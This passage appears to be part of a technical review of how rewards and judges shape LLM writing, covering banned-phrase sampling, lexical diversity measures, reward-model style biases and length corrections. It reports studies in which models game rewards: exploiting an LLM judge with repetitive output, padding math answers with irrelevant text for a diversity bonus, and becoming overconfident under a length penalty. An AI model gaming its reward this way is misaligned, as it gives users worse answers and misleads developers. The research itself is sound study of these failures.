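Paech and colleagues suppress the phrases in two ways. One, the Antislop Sampler, works while the model is writing. Once a whole banned phrase has appeared, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where the strength s runs from 0 to 1, and samples again. Banning individual tokens outright does more damage. If the model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

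With a moderate s, the model can still use a penalised word when the prompt requires it. Suppose someone asks for an essay on tapestry, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only 5% as likely as "Tapestry", so a sampler with a 10% cutoff excludes it and the model writes "Tapestry". In a test with s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the model was prompted to use them.

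This backtracking cut writing speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000, so the researchers also built a training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Wherever the sampler backtracked, FTPO lowers the score of the rejected token, such as "Elara", and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". It stops raising an alternative once its score exceeds the rejected token's by a set margin, and it keeps all other tokens' scores close to their original values. The researchers compared FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on preferred and rejected outputs that lacks these safeguards.

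The results for gemma-3-12b, with lexical diversity set to 100 for the untrained model, were:

| Training | Phrases banned | Removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
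| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The sampler removed every banned phrase and slightly raised writing quality, whereas token banning with 8,000 phrases lowered quality to 28. On Mistral-Small, FTPO removed 89% of 1,000 phrases, and quality rose by 1.7 points. Training damaged Llama-3.3-70B more easily, so the researchers trained only its final layer, which removed 66% of the phrases.

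Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also had an unintended effect. With the longest list of phrases, it reduced the model's lexical diversity by a quarter, partly because of its settings. When DPO kept the model closer to its starting point, quality fell by less than 1%, but it removed only about 75% of the phrases on a shorter list.

FTPO could do even more damage without its safeguards. Paech and colleagues varied them one at a time:

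| FTPO setting | Phrases removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tokens held tightly to their original scores | 56% | 69.7 |
| Default | 85% | 67.9 |
| Trained tokens not held to their original scores | 95% | 39.7 |
| Stopping margin effectively off | 98% | 19.6 |

The version that removed the largest share of overused phrases wrote a single word over and over. Choosing a setting by removal rate alone would have selected that version.

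Language models did all the quality scoring, with GPT-5 rating writing quality and Claude Sonnet 4 rating the long stories. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to consider spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. That should be enough to detect a badly damaged model, but it is weak evidence of whether people enjoy the stories more without the stock phrases, and the researchers call for tests with human raters. The removal rate also covers only banned phrases, so it would miss a new overused phrase that replaced an old one. To address this, their software runs a second round to find overused phrases that emerge after the first bans.

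### Repetition as a warning sign

Repetition can also be a sign that a model has learned to exploit its judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write stories. In the baseline method, an LLM judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose steadily during training, but the model's win rate against its untrained version soon stopped improving consistently. Its n-gram repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and some stories contained stray symbols or foreign words. In one sentence, for example, a reporter had covered small-town oddities for "__+#".

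Their own method introduces the 13 criteria one at a time, every 100 training steps, and has the judge compare stories in pairs. The resulting model's repetition score was only 7.52, and three professional annotators preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. Lower repetition therefore went along with better stories, even though none of the 13 criteria mentions repeated wording.

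A rise in repetition is a reason to read the stories, but it doesn't prove that they have got worse. The baseline model's stories were more repetitive than the untrained model's, but still won 57.5% of the comparisons between the two, as judged by GPT-5.2. The repetition scores also have no error margins, so it's hard to say how large a rise should worry a developer.

If a developer subtracted the repetition score from the reward, the score would become a less reliable sign of repetition, because the model might learn to make the same point in different words.

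## Rewarding varied vocabulary

A reward for lexical diversity, like a repetition penalty, discourages a model from reusing words. A better reason for it than a dislike of repetition is that varied vocabulary often goes with skill. A writer must know "renew", "extend" and "prolong" to choose among them. In stories told by 41 learners of French at two levels and 23 native speakers, measures of lexical diversity were a fair guide to how well the speakers knew the language.

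Essay graders also seem to respond to varied vocabulary. *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, the study in which links between sentences made no difference to students' grades, found that the three best predictors of a grade were lexical diversity, rarer words, and more words before the main verb.

These speakers and students presumably used varied words because they knew them, not because they were trying to raise a diversity score. Anyone with a thesaurus can vary their words without that knowledge, and so can a language model that has learned to avoid the most probable word.

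### Measuring variety

The type–token ratio is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths, because it falls as a text grows. Words like "the" and "to" keep recurring, while new words become rarer. In the lease notice, the ratio is 1.00 after eight words, 0.81 after 16, 0.67 after 24 and 0.61 at the end.

In longer texts, the number of distinct words grows roughly as a power of the length. With an exponent of 0.6, a text ten times as long has about four times as many distinct words, so its ratio of distinct words to total words is about 40% as high. A developer who ranked letters by this ratio would mostly be ranking them from shortest to longest.

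MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is much less sensitive to length. It is the average number of words that a text can run before its type–token ratio drops to a threshold, usually 0.72. A program works it out like this:

1. Start at the first word and recalculate the ratio after each word.
2. When the ratio reaches 0.72 or less, count one stretch and start again from the next word.
3. Count any words left over at the end as (1 − r) / (1 − 0.72) of a stretch, where r is their ratio.
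4. Divide the number of words in the text by the number of stretches.
5. Do the same from the last word to the first, and average the two results.

In the lease notice, the ratio first drops below the threshold at the 21st word, where it is 15/21, or 0.714. The remaining 12 words include one repeat, so their ratio is 0.917 and they count as 0.30 of a stretch. The forward MTLD is therefore 33/1.30, or 25.4. The backward MTLD is 19.8, and the notice's score is the average of the two, 22.6.

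Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis tested MTLD against five other measures in 2010, using two collections of texts. MTLD was the only one that did not vary with text length. They still advised researchers to use it alongside two of the others, since each seemed to capture something different about vocabulary.

MTLD is less affected by text length because it restarts its count of distinct words with each new stretch of text, but this also means that repetition between stretches has little effect on the score. If the landlord prints the whole notice twice on one page, the type–token ratio halves to 0.30, but MTLD only falls from 22.6 to 20.0.

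### Several names for one thing

The notice repeats a word 13 times. Eight of those repeats are "the", "May" and "1", which have no sensible substitutes, and one is "renew". The other four are "lease" and "form", twice each. A writer who wants a higher score will therefore probably start with the two nouns that the tenant most needs to keep straight:

> The lease ends on 31 May. To renew the tenancy, sign the renewal form and return the document by 1 May. If the paperwork arrives after 1 May, the agreement will not renew.

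This version has 24 distinct words out of 33, so its type–token ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.73. Its MTLD rises by almost half, from 22.6 to 33.4. But a tenant who takes "the document" to mean the lease might sign the form, put it in a drawer and post the lease back to the landlord. "The paperwork" could mean both the form and the lease. The tenant may also wonder whether "the agreement" is the lease or something that comes with the renewal.

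The brothers H. W. and F. G. Fowler criticized this habit in 1906, calling it "elegant variation". Futility Closet's *Elegant Variation* (2019) reproduces a newspaper sentence that H. W. Fowler collected, in which Bohemia is about to "elect women deputies, for Sweden already has several lady deputies". Fowler asked what Bohemia had done "that its females should be mere women". The writer only wanted to avoid repeating "women", but readers reasonably look for a new meaning when the word changes.

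The Fowlers allowed writers to vary a word only if repeating it would cause "some awkwardness, such as ambiguity or noticeable monotony", a rule Philip Taylor quotes in a comment on Language Log's *Ask LLOG* (2022). A diversity score goes up with variation whether or not repeating the word would have been awkward.

Changing a word is riskier in legal writing, because a court may ask what the change meant. The University of Texas' *Inelegant Variation*, a page of advice on legal writing, gives a clumsily repetitive sentence and then a "corrected" version. In the correction, a manager sees ice near "the soda machine" and asks staff to watch the floor by "the soft-drink dispenser" so that no water collects near "the carbonated-beverage appliance". A juror might picture three different machines. The page attributes this kind of variation to what Fowler called "the advice given to young writers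 never to use the same word twice".

The US government's Federal Plain Language Guidelines likewise tell officials to keep the same term for the same thing, so a leaflet that starts with "senior citizens" should not switch to "the elderly" and then "the aged".

Swapping in synonyms does the most harm to technical terms. Language Log mentions writers who run copied papers through a thesaurus to fool plagiarism detectors, which turns "breast cancer" into "bosom peril" and "signal to noise ratio" into "flag to clamor proportion". Both phrases would score well on a measure of lexical diversity. Language Log also repeats a reader's story about a secretary in Germany who changed "statistically significant" to "numerically interesting", apparently without meaning to deceive anyone.

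Repetition that grates is often a sign that the sentence needs rebuilding. The Signpost (2022), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, says that writers often reach for synonyms when the real trouble is needlessly complex syntax, and so treat the symptom instead of the cause. The soda machine could appear once, if the manager "had seen ice near the soda machine and had asked other employees to keep the floor there dry". The lease notice can lose some repeats in the same way:

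> The lease ends on 31 May. To renew, sign and return the renewal form by 1 May. If the form arrives late, the lease will not renew.

The rewrite that repeats "the lease" and "the form" has 20 distinct words out of 27, a ratio of 0.74. The synonym version has a ratio of 0.73, so the two score about the same, even though a reader confused by the synonyms could lose their flat.

There is something to be said for variation when the second name carries information. French newspapers treat it as good style, and a French reader who meets a politician by name and then as "the Mayor of Marseille" has learned what job he holds. By contrast, a reader learns nothing from the Boston newspaper that called bananas "the elongated yellow fruit" after first mention. (The Signpost reprints the story, from Charles W. Morton, that the staff went on using the phrase with the office fruit seller whenever the young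 man responsible was in earshot.)

### What readers make of thesaurus words

Fowler also tells writers in *The King's English* to prefer the familiar word to the far-fetched and the short word to the long. A century later, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer tested similar advice in his 2006 paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*.

In the first experiment, 71 Stanford students read extracts from personal statements for graduate study in English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer had made a highly complex version of each extract by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A moderately complex version had about a third as many replacements. The students were less inclined to admit the applicant when the wording was more complex.

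A thesaurus often offers words that don't quite fit, so the students may have been put off by clumsy word choices rather than long words. To address this, Oppenheimer took a dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced those of nine letters or more with shorter synonyms. If clumsy substitutions were the problem, the simpler version should have fared worse, but students who read it rated its author as more intelligent than those who read the original did.

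These experiments tested long words rather than varied ones, and the students were judging the writer. Unlike a tenant, they did not have to act on what they read. Still, the procedure in the first experiment backfired, and it is close to what a model or a nervous student might do to raise a vocabulary score.

This seems to conflict with the essay grades. The likely explanation is that able students use rarer and more varied words because they know which ones fit, while Oppenheimer's rewrites changed the words but not the writer's ability. A grader who sees only the finished essay may not be able to tell whether the vocabulary reflects the writer's ability or swapped words, especially if the swaps are good.

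### Synonyms as cure and symptom

People who want machine-written text to sound less mechanical get opposite advice about synonyms. Cognella's *Editor's Toolkit*, a guide from a textbook publisher, treats repeated vocabulary as a sign that a language model wrote the text. It tells authors to highlight the repeated word, search for synonyms and replace it, "using as many of the suggested alternatives as possible". Cognella says this adds specificity and subtlety, improves the style and exposes students to a wider range of language.

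The last of those benefits is plausible, and swapping one "however" for "but" is unlikely to confuse anyone. The first is harder to believe. Choosing a synonym because it fits better makes the text more specific, but an author who uses as many synonyms as possible can't be choosing them for their fit. In a textbook, the most repeated word on a page is also quite likely to be the term the page teaches. Applying the advice to the lease notice would produce something very like the version with "the tenancy" and "the paperwork".

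Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide by volunteer editors, lists elegant variation as a sign of machine writing and attributes it to a repetition penalty. Its example is an article about the Soviet artist Vladimir Yankilevsky, which calls his circle "non-conformist artists", then "like-minded artists", then "Russian avant-garde artists". The article calls what they opposed both "socialist realism" and "state-imposed artistic norms". Readers have to work out whether the different names refer to the same artists and the same rules.

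The same passage uses "constraints" three times. An editor who followed Cognella's advice would replace at least one of them, which would make the passage a better example for the Wikipedia list. A text can easily use too many synonyms for one thing while the rest of its vocabulary has too little variety.

The editors caution that people whose first language isn't English may also avoid repeating words, and that Italian schools often teach pupils to do so. They also advise against treating the signs as the problem, since removing them may just make machine text harder to detect while invented facts or a promotional slant stay in the article.

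### Whether machine writing has a small vocabulary

Cognella's advice assumes that language models repeat themselves more than people do. Roongta and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tried out MTLD for SlopBench, intending to count low diversity as slop. They calculated MTLD for 120 outputs per model in each of the four kinds of writing, and all 18 models averaged higher than the matching human texts in all four. If low diversity meant slop, every model they tested would write less slop than people do.

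Some of that gap may come from short texts. The gap was widest for tweets and chat messages, and the program skipped most of the shorter human ones because it needs at least 20 words to calculate MTLD. Even in texts that meet this minimum, one more repeated word can halve the score. A 20-word message with one repeated word has a ratio of 0.95, counts as 0.18 of a stretch and scores 112, while one with two repeats scores 56.

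Email is the fairest comparison because the lengths are similar. The human emails, from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, had a median of 90 words, and the email tasks typically allowed up to 110. The human emails scored 101.5 on average. Every model scored higher, from 107.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini, which nearly closed the gap, to 149.8 for Grok 4.5. But Enron's staff were not answering the same requests, and a quick note to a colleague about a meeting needs fewer different words than an email carefully refusing a customer a discount, whoever writes it.

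Roongta and colleagues cite two other studies that found diversity falling. Gude and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions used less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than an earlier generation without that training. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that writing assistants make people's texts more alike in complexity and weaken the signs of who wrote them.

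These findings don't contradict SlopBench, because they compare machine writing with different baselines. Suppose human emails average 100 on MTLD, the older models 140 and the newer ones 120. Diversity has then fallen by a seventh between generations but is still a fifth higher than in human writing. Diversity can also appear to fall if the newer models write longer answers, because the plain type–token ratio drops as a text gets longer, even if the models choose words exactly as before.

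Variety within a text also doesn't imply variety between texts. If a landlord sends the synonym version of the notice to ten tenants, each letter has a ratio of 0.73, but the ten together have a ratio of 0.07, with 24 distinct words out of 330. For example, Mistral Large's MTLD was in the middle of the 18 models, but it repeated its openings far more than any other model. Readers who complain that AI writing all sounds the same may be comparing many texts, in which case MTLD can't be used to check their complaint.

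### Training for variety

Variety between answers is useful when someone wants several to choose from. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it recommended Tokyo 97 times.

They tried to fix this by having the model write several answers to each request, usually four, and rewarding it for differences in meaning as well as for quality. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. The reward for a set of answers is

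sum of quality scores + α × log det(L + γI).

L is a table of similarities between the answers, α sets how much diversity counts, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, gets larger as the answers become less alike. For two answers with similarity c, the determinant is (1 + γ)² − c².

The choice of measure mattered even in the city task. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the determinant, the model recommended 11 cities. When they rewarded the average distance between answers instead, it mostly recommended New Orleans (48 times) and Asheville (37), because two groups of answers that are far apart are enough to give a high average.

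On school mathematics problems, the model learned to earn the diversity reward without offering a different solution. At first the quality score depended only on whether the final answer was right, so the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one case it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then added a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

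Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the question, so that answers that strayed off topic would get a lower reward. The model still added text that was useless to the reader, but the text was now related to the question. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, the model correctly answered five, then invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

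Training produced more varied answers with little or no loss of quality once the reward model scored the whole answer, including anything after the solution. On mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same (76.8% before, 76.3% after).

Even then, a strong enough reward for diversity did damage. The setting γ keeps the logarithm from falling too far when answers are nearly identical, and a smaller γ makes the reward for diversity steeper. For two answers, being unrelated rather than identical adds log(4/3), or 0.29, to the reward when γ is 1, but 1.75 when γ is 0.1. The results below use α = 1 for general instructions and α = 2 for mathematics. "Distinct words" is the type–token ratio of ten answers combined.

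| γ | Distinct words, instructions | Quality, instructions | Distinct words, mathematics | Correct, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 6.56 | 0.13 | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 6.72 | 0.15 | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.44 | 0.38 | 63.5% |

Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.5 seems to have done no harm. Lowering it further to 0.1 produced by far the most varied vocabulary and by far the worst answers. The small rise in instruction quality at 0.5 is probably not meaningful, because another table in the paper gives 5.92 instead of 6.56 for what appears to be the same model at γ = 1. The drop in quality at 0.1 is far too large for such a discrepancy to explain.

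The training rewarded differences in meaning, and the distinct words were a side effect. Chen and colleagues also tested a rival method that encourages variety more directly, by rewarding the model for being less predictable in choosing each token. Compared with ordinary training, this method raised the share of distinct words on general instructions from 0.24 to 0.36 but lowered quality from 5.65 to 4.71. On mathematics, it hardly changed the vocabulary and did no harm.

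The quality scores for instructions come from the same small reward model that supplied the reward in training, so they may overstate the quality of the trained models' answers. Human participants compared sets of answers to 18 prompts and mostly agreed with GPT-4o-mini that the new method's answers were more diverse. Chen and colleagues asked them only about diversity, so the comparison doesn't show whether readers would prefer those answers.

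## Correcting a learned judge for one feature at a time

The penalties and rewards for length, repetition and vocabulary described so far were deliberate. A reward model or LLM judge can also learn to reward stylistic features unintentionally, because those features are common in the answers people prefer. Developers have tried to correct these learned preferences, usually one feature at a time and most often starting with length.

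### How a feature becomes a shortcut

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested reward models in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, using human comparisons in which people chose the longer answer 58% of the time. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model.) A program that always picked the longer answer would get 58% of these pairs right while ignoring their content. Length is also much easier to detect than a wrong date, so a reward model can easily learn to rely on length.

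Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model could fit those choices by giving every answer with a list a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, regardless of the list's content. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.18 points.

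Length bias was the first of these problems to get much attention. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended only on length. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), this reward reproduced most of the improvement that developers had been getting from real reward models.

Singhal's team also tried balancing the training pairs by length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. On the WebGPT dataset, balancing cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Apparently the model had learned little from that dataset except length. On the RLCD dataset, balancing only cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

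### Pairs that differ in one feature

Longer answers may also contain more information, so a correlation with length doesn't prove that a judge rewards length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. They used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily).

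GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because rewriting also changes an answer in other ways and both rewrites had those changes. A rewrite can still change the content along with the feature. In the sample pair for length, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful.

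Three people then voted on each pair. For vagueness, they were authors of the paper, since the questions were about language-processing research. The researchers compared the majority votes with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges. They report two numbers for each feature:

- skew, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the judge disagrees with the human majority.

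The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the version with more list structure in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The LLM judges' weakness was flattery, which they preferred in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features.

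Automatic labels for the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model, so the model tended to favor features that people slightly disliked.

Jargon shows how this can happen. In the training data, people chose the answer with jargon slightly more often than not, but in the rewritten pairs they chose it only about a fifth of the time. In ordinary answers, technical words often come with expertise. The rewriting adds the words without the expertise, which only makes the text harder to read. Different people judged the two sets, which may account for part of the gap.

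The miscalibration figures are less reliable than the skew figures because the voters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, which gave an average agreement of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The comparison is inexact because the voters could also declare a tie. Still, for these two features the majority vote on any single pair may be largely chance, in which case no judge could match it reliably. The skew for length is more reliable because the voters chose the longer version a third of the time, whereas coin tosses would have chosen it half the time.

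### Retraining on counterexamples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, so that it saw the feature in losing answers. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the features differed a lot. The changes below are in percentage points:

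| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The whole improvement comes from correcting for vagueness and jargon, the only features whose intervals exclude zero. The vagueness result also depends on the authors' own votes.

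The small increase for structure could be noise, but it is what one would expect, because the new pairs teach a reward model to penalize the feature whether or not readers dislike it. Before the retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did, so reducing that preference made the models agree less with people.

Training one model on the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together worked nearly as well as correcting each feature separately. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for people. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, dropped by about 0.9% on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a writing model with the corrected reward models, so it's unknown whether the corrections would lead to better answers.

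### Controlling a ranking for style

Another approach leaves the judge alone and corrects the ranking. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. A developer could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as a logistic regression on the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

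P(judge prefers the model's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + q + c × d)).

Here m depends on the model, q depends on the instruction, and d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. After the regression estimates c, the program sets d to zero and averages the probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with answers that are always 200 words longer than the baseline's, and each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the exponent. The 60% corresponds to an exponent of 0.41. Subtracting 0.6 for length leaves −0.19, or a win rate of 45%, so the model now loses to the baseline.

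According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena's voters also like long answers, so the uncorrected LLM judge probably favored length even more than they do.

The regression estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This requires both long and short answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model never writes a short answer, its corrected win rate is an extrapolation. The paper suggests asking such a model for some shorter or longer answers. The correction can also be incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its answers.

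Chatbot Arena used the same idea for human votes. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that ran the site, added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model behind its ranking:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄)).

The d terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each β is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The scores s_A and s_B rank the models with those four features held equal. Arena calls this only a first step. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length and formatting in the same way, and also for how long an answer takes to load.

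Both corrections assume that the style term measures only style, but a model's longer answers may be longer because they explain more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates the qualities that win a comparison into those that don't depend on length, including correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which does. A length term captures some of the effect of information, so the correction removes credit for useful content as well as for padding. The paper proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead.

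Arena's method also gives all voters the same weights, so it can't reflect the disagreement among users about features such as tables.

Even a perfectly corrected ranking only estimates which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike. Someone choosing a model also gets the formatting and length of its answers, so the uncorrected ranking may be more useful to them.

### Subtracting a length effect from the reward

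A reward has to be corrected before a model trains on it, whereas a ranking can be corrected after the models are finished. The simplest method is a length penalty. The version Huang and colleagues used for comparison subtracts 0.001 points per character, or one point per 1,000 characters.

A fixed penalty may be far too strong for one reward model and too weak for another. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the length effect from answers the reward model has already scored. For each length l, a local regression estimates f(l), the typical reward for answers of about that length. The corrected lead of one answer over another is

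(r₁ − r₂) − (f(l₁) − f(l₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Suppose a 1,200-character answer scores 3.1 and a 400-character answer scores 2.0. If answers of those lengths typically score 2.6 and 1.2, length accounts for 1.4 points of difference. The long answer's lead of 1.1 becomes a deficit of 0.3, and the short answer wins.

This subtraction is correct only if long answers are on average no better than short ones, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. If 0.5 of those 1.4 points reflected real quality, the program should have subtracted only 0.9, and the long answer should have won by 0.2.

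Across 33 reward models, the method improved the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. The effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

A fixed penalty also overcorrects long answers. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, then levels off and sometimes falls slightly, so a penalty that grows with every word punishes long answers for a bonus they never received. Their method trains a small second model to learn this curve. With this method, the reward model got more pairs right when the better answer was shorter and fewer when it was longer, as expected if it relied less on length.

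Some newer reward models have overcorrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The concise solutions averaged 171 words if correct and 184 if incorrect, and wordier versions of the correct solutions averaged 477. An older reward model did better when the correct solution was wordy, but several recent ones did worse, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. The developers of these recent models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

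All these corrections assume that readers don't value the feature in itself, at least on average. That assumption is doubtful for length, which most Arena users liked, and whether it holds depends on the question. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Yuyan Bu and colleagues in which two common corrections more than doubled the error rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer. Bu's team then built a reward model that adjusts how much length counts according to the request. GPT-4o preferred answers from the resulting model in 37% of comparisons and answers from an uncorrected model in 28%, even though the resulting model's answers were shorter. This was only one training run, but letting the correction depend on the request seems sensible, since a tenant who asks for a deadline needs a shorter answer than one who asks how to dispute a deposit.

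### When the pressure moves to another feature

Even if a correction stops a model from earning reward through length, training can still push the model towards some other feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It is a kind of off-target drift, like the changes in grammar that a length penalty can cause.

They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a much larger reward model, with

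reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.

They trained four times at each λ value (0, 4 and 8). They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, for which the models had to write their own answers and state how likely each was to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
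| Average answer, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers from 204 to 170 tokens and left MMLU accuracy about the same. But the model got 41% of the open questions right instead of 56%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty must be responsible.

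The proposed explanation is that expressing caution takes extra words. If a user asks about a deadline, a length penalty favours "It's 1 May" over "It's probably 1 May, but check your lease". The reward model may also favour the more certain answer. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A model penalised for length can therefore save tokens and gain reward by sounding certain.

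Yet stated confidence rose by only 0.04. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that increase came from the model getting more questions wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model favoured confident answers more by the end of training, or whether the model had started to refuse questions. The penalty may have damaged the model's ability to answer open questions, with the extra confidence as a minor side effect. The distinction hardly matters to a tenant given the wrong deadline, but it affects what a developer should fix.

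The size of the damage is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the accuracy of 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the results for the weaker penalty could mostly be chance.

A length penalty might also encourage a model to flatter users by taking their side. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a right answer when the user questioned it.

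### Why a fixed set of texts can't reveal the difference

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of texts. They confirm that the reward no longer correlates with length and that the reward model still scores the better answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can always show whether the correction removed the bias or moved it elsewhere.

Their proof uses a simple world in which an answer has three properties, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The uncorrected reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it:

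before: reward = length + confidence + quality

after: reward = confidence + quality.

In the fixed set of texts, the three properties are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. But in the answers of the model about to be trained, they may be related. Once length stops earning reward, the answers get shorter, and whatever goes with length in that model's writing changes too. With β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the average of another property changes by

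−(its correlation with length) / β.

With β = 1, four starting models can produce four different outcomes. (The numbers adapt the published example so that shorter answers are more confident, as in the experiment.)

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
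| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Bias relocated |
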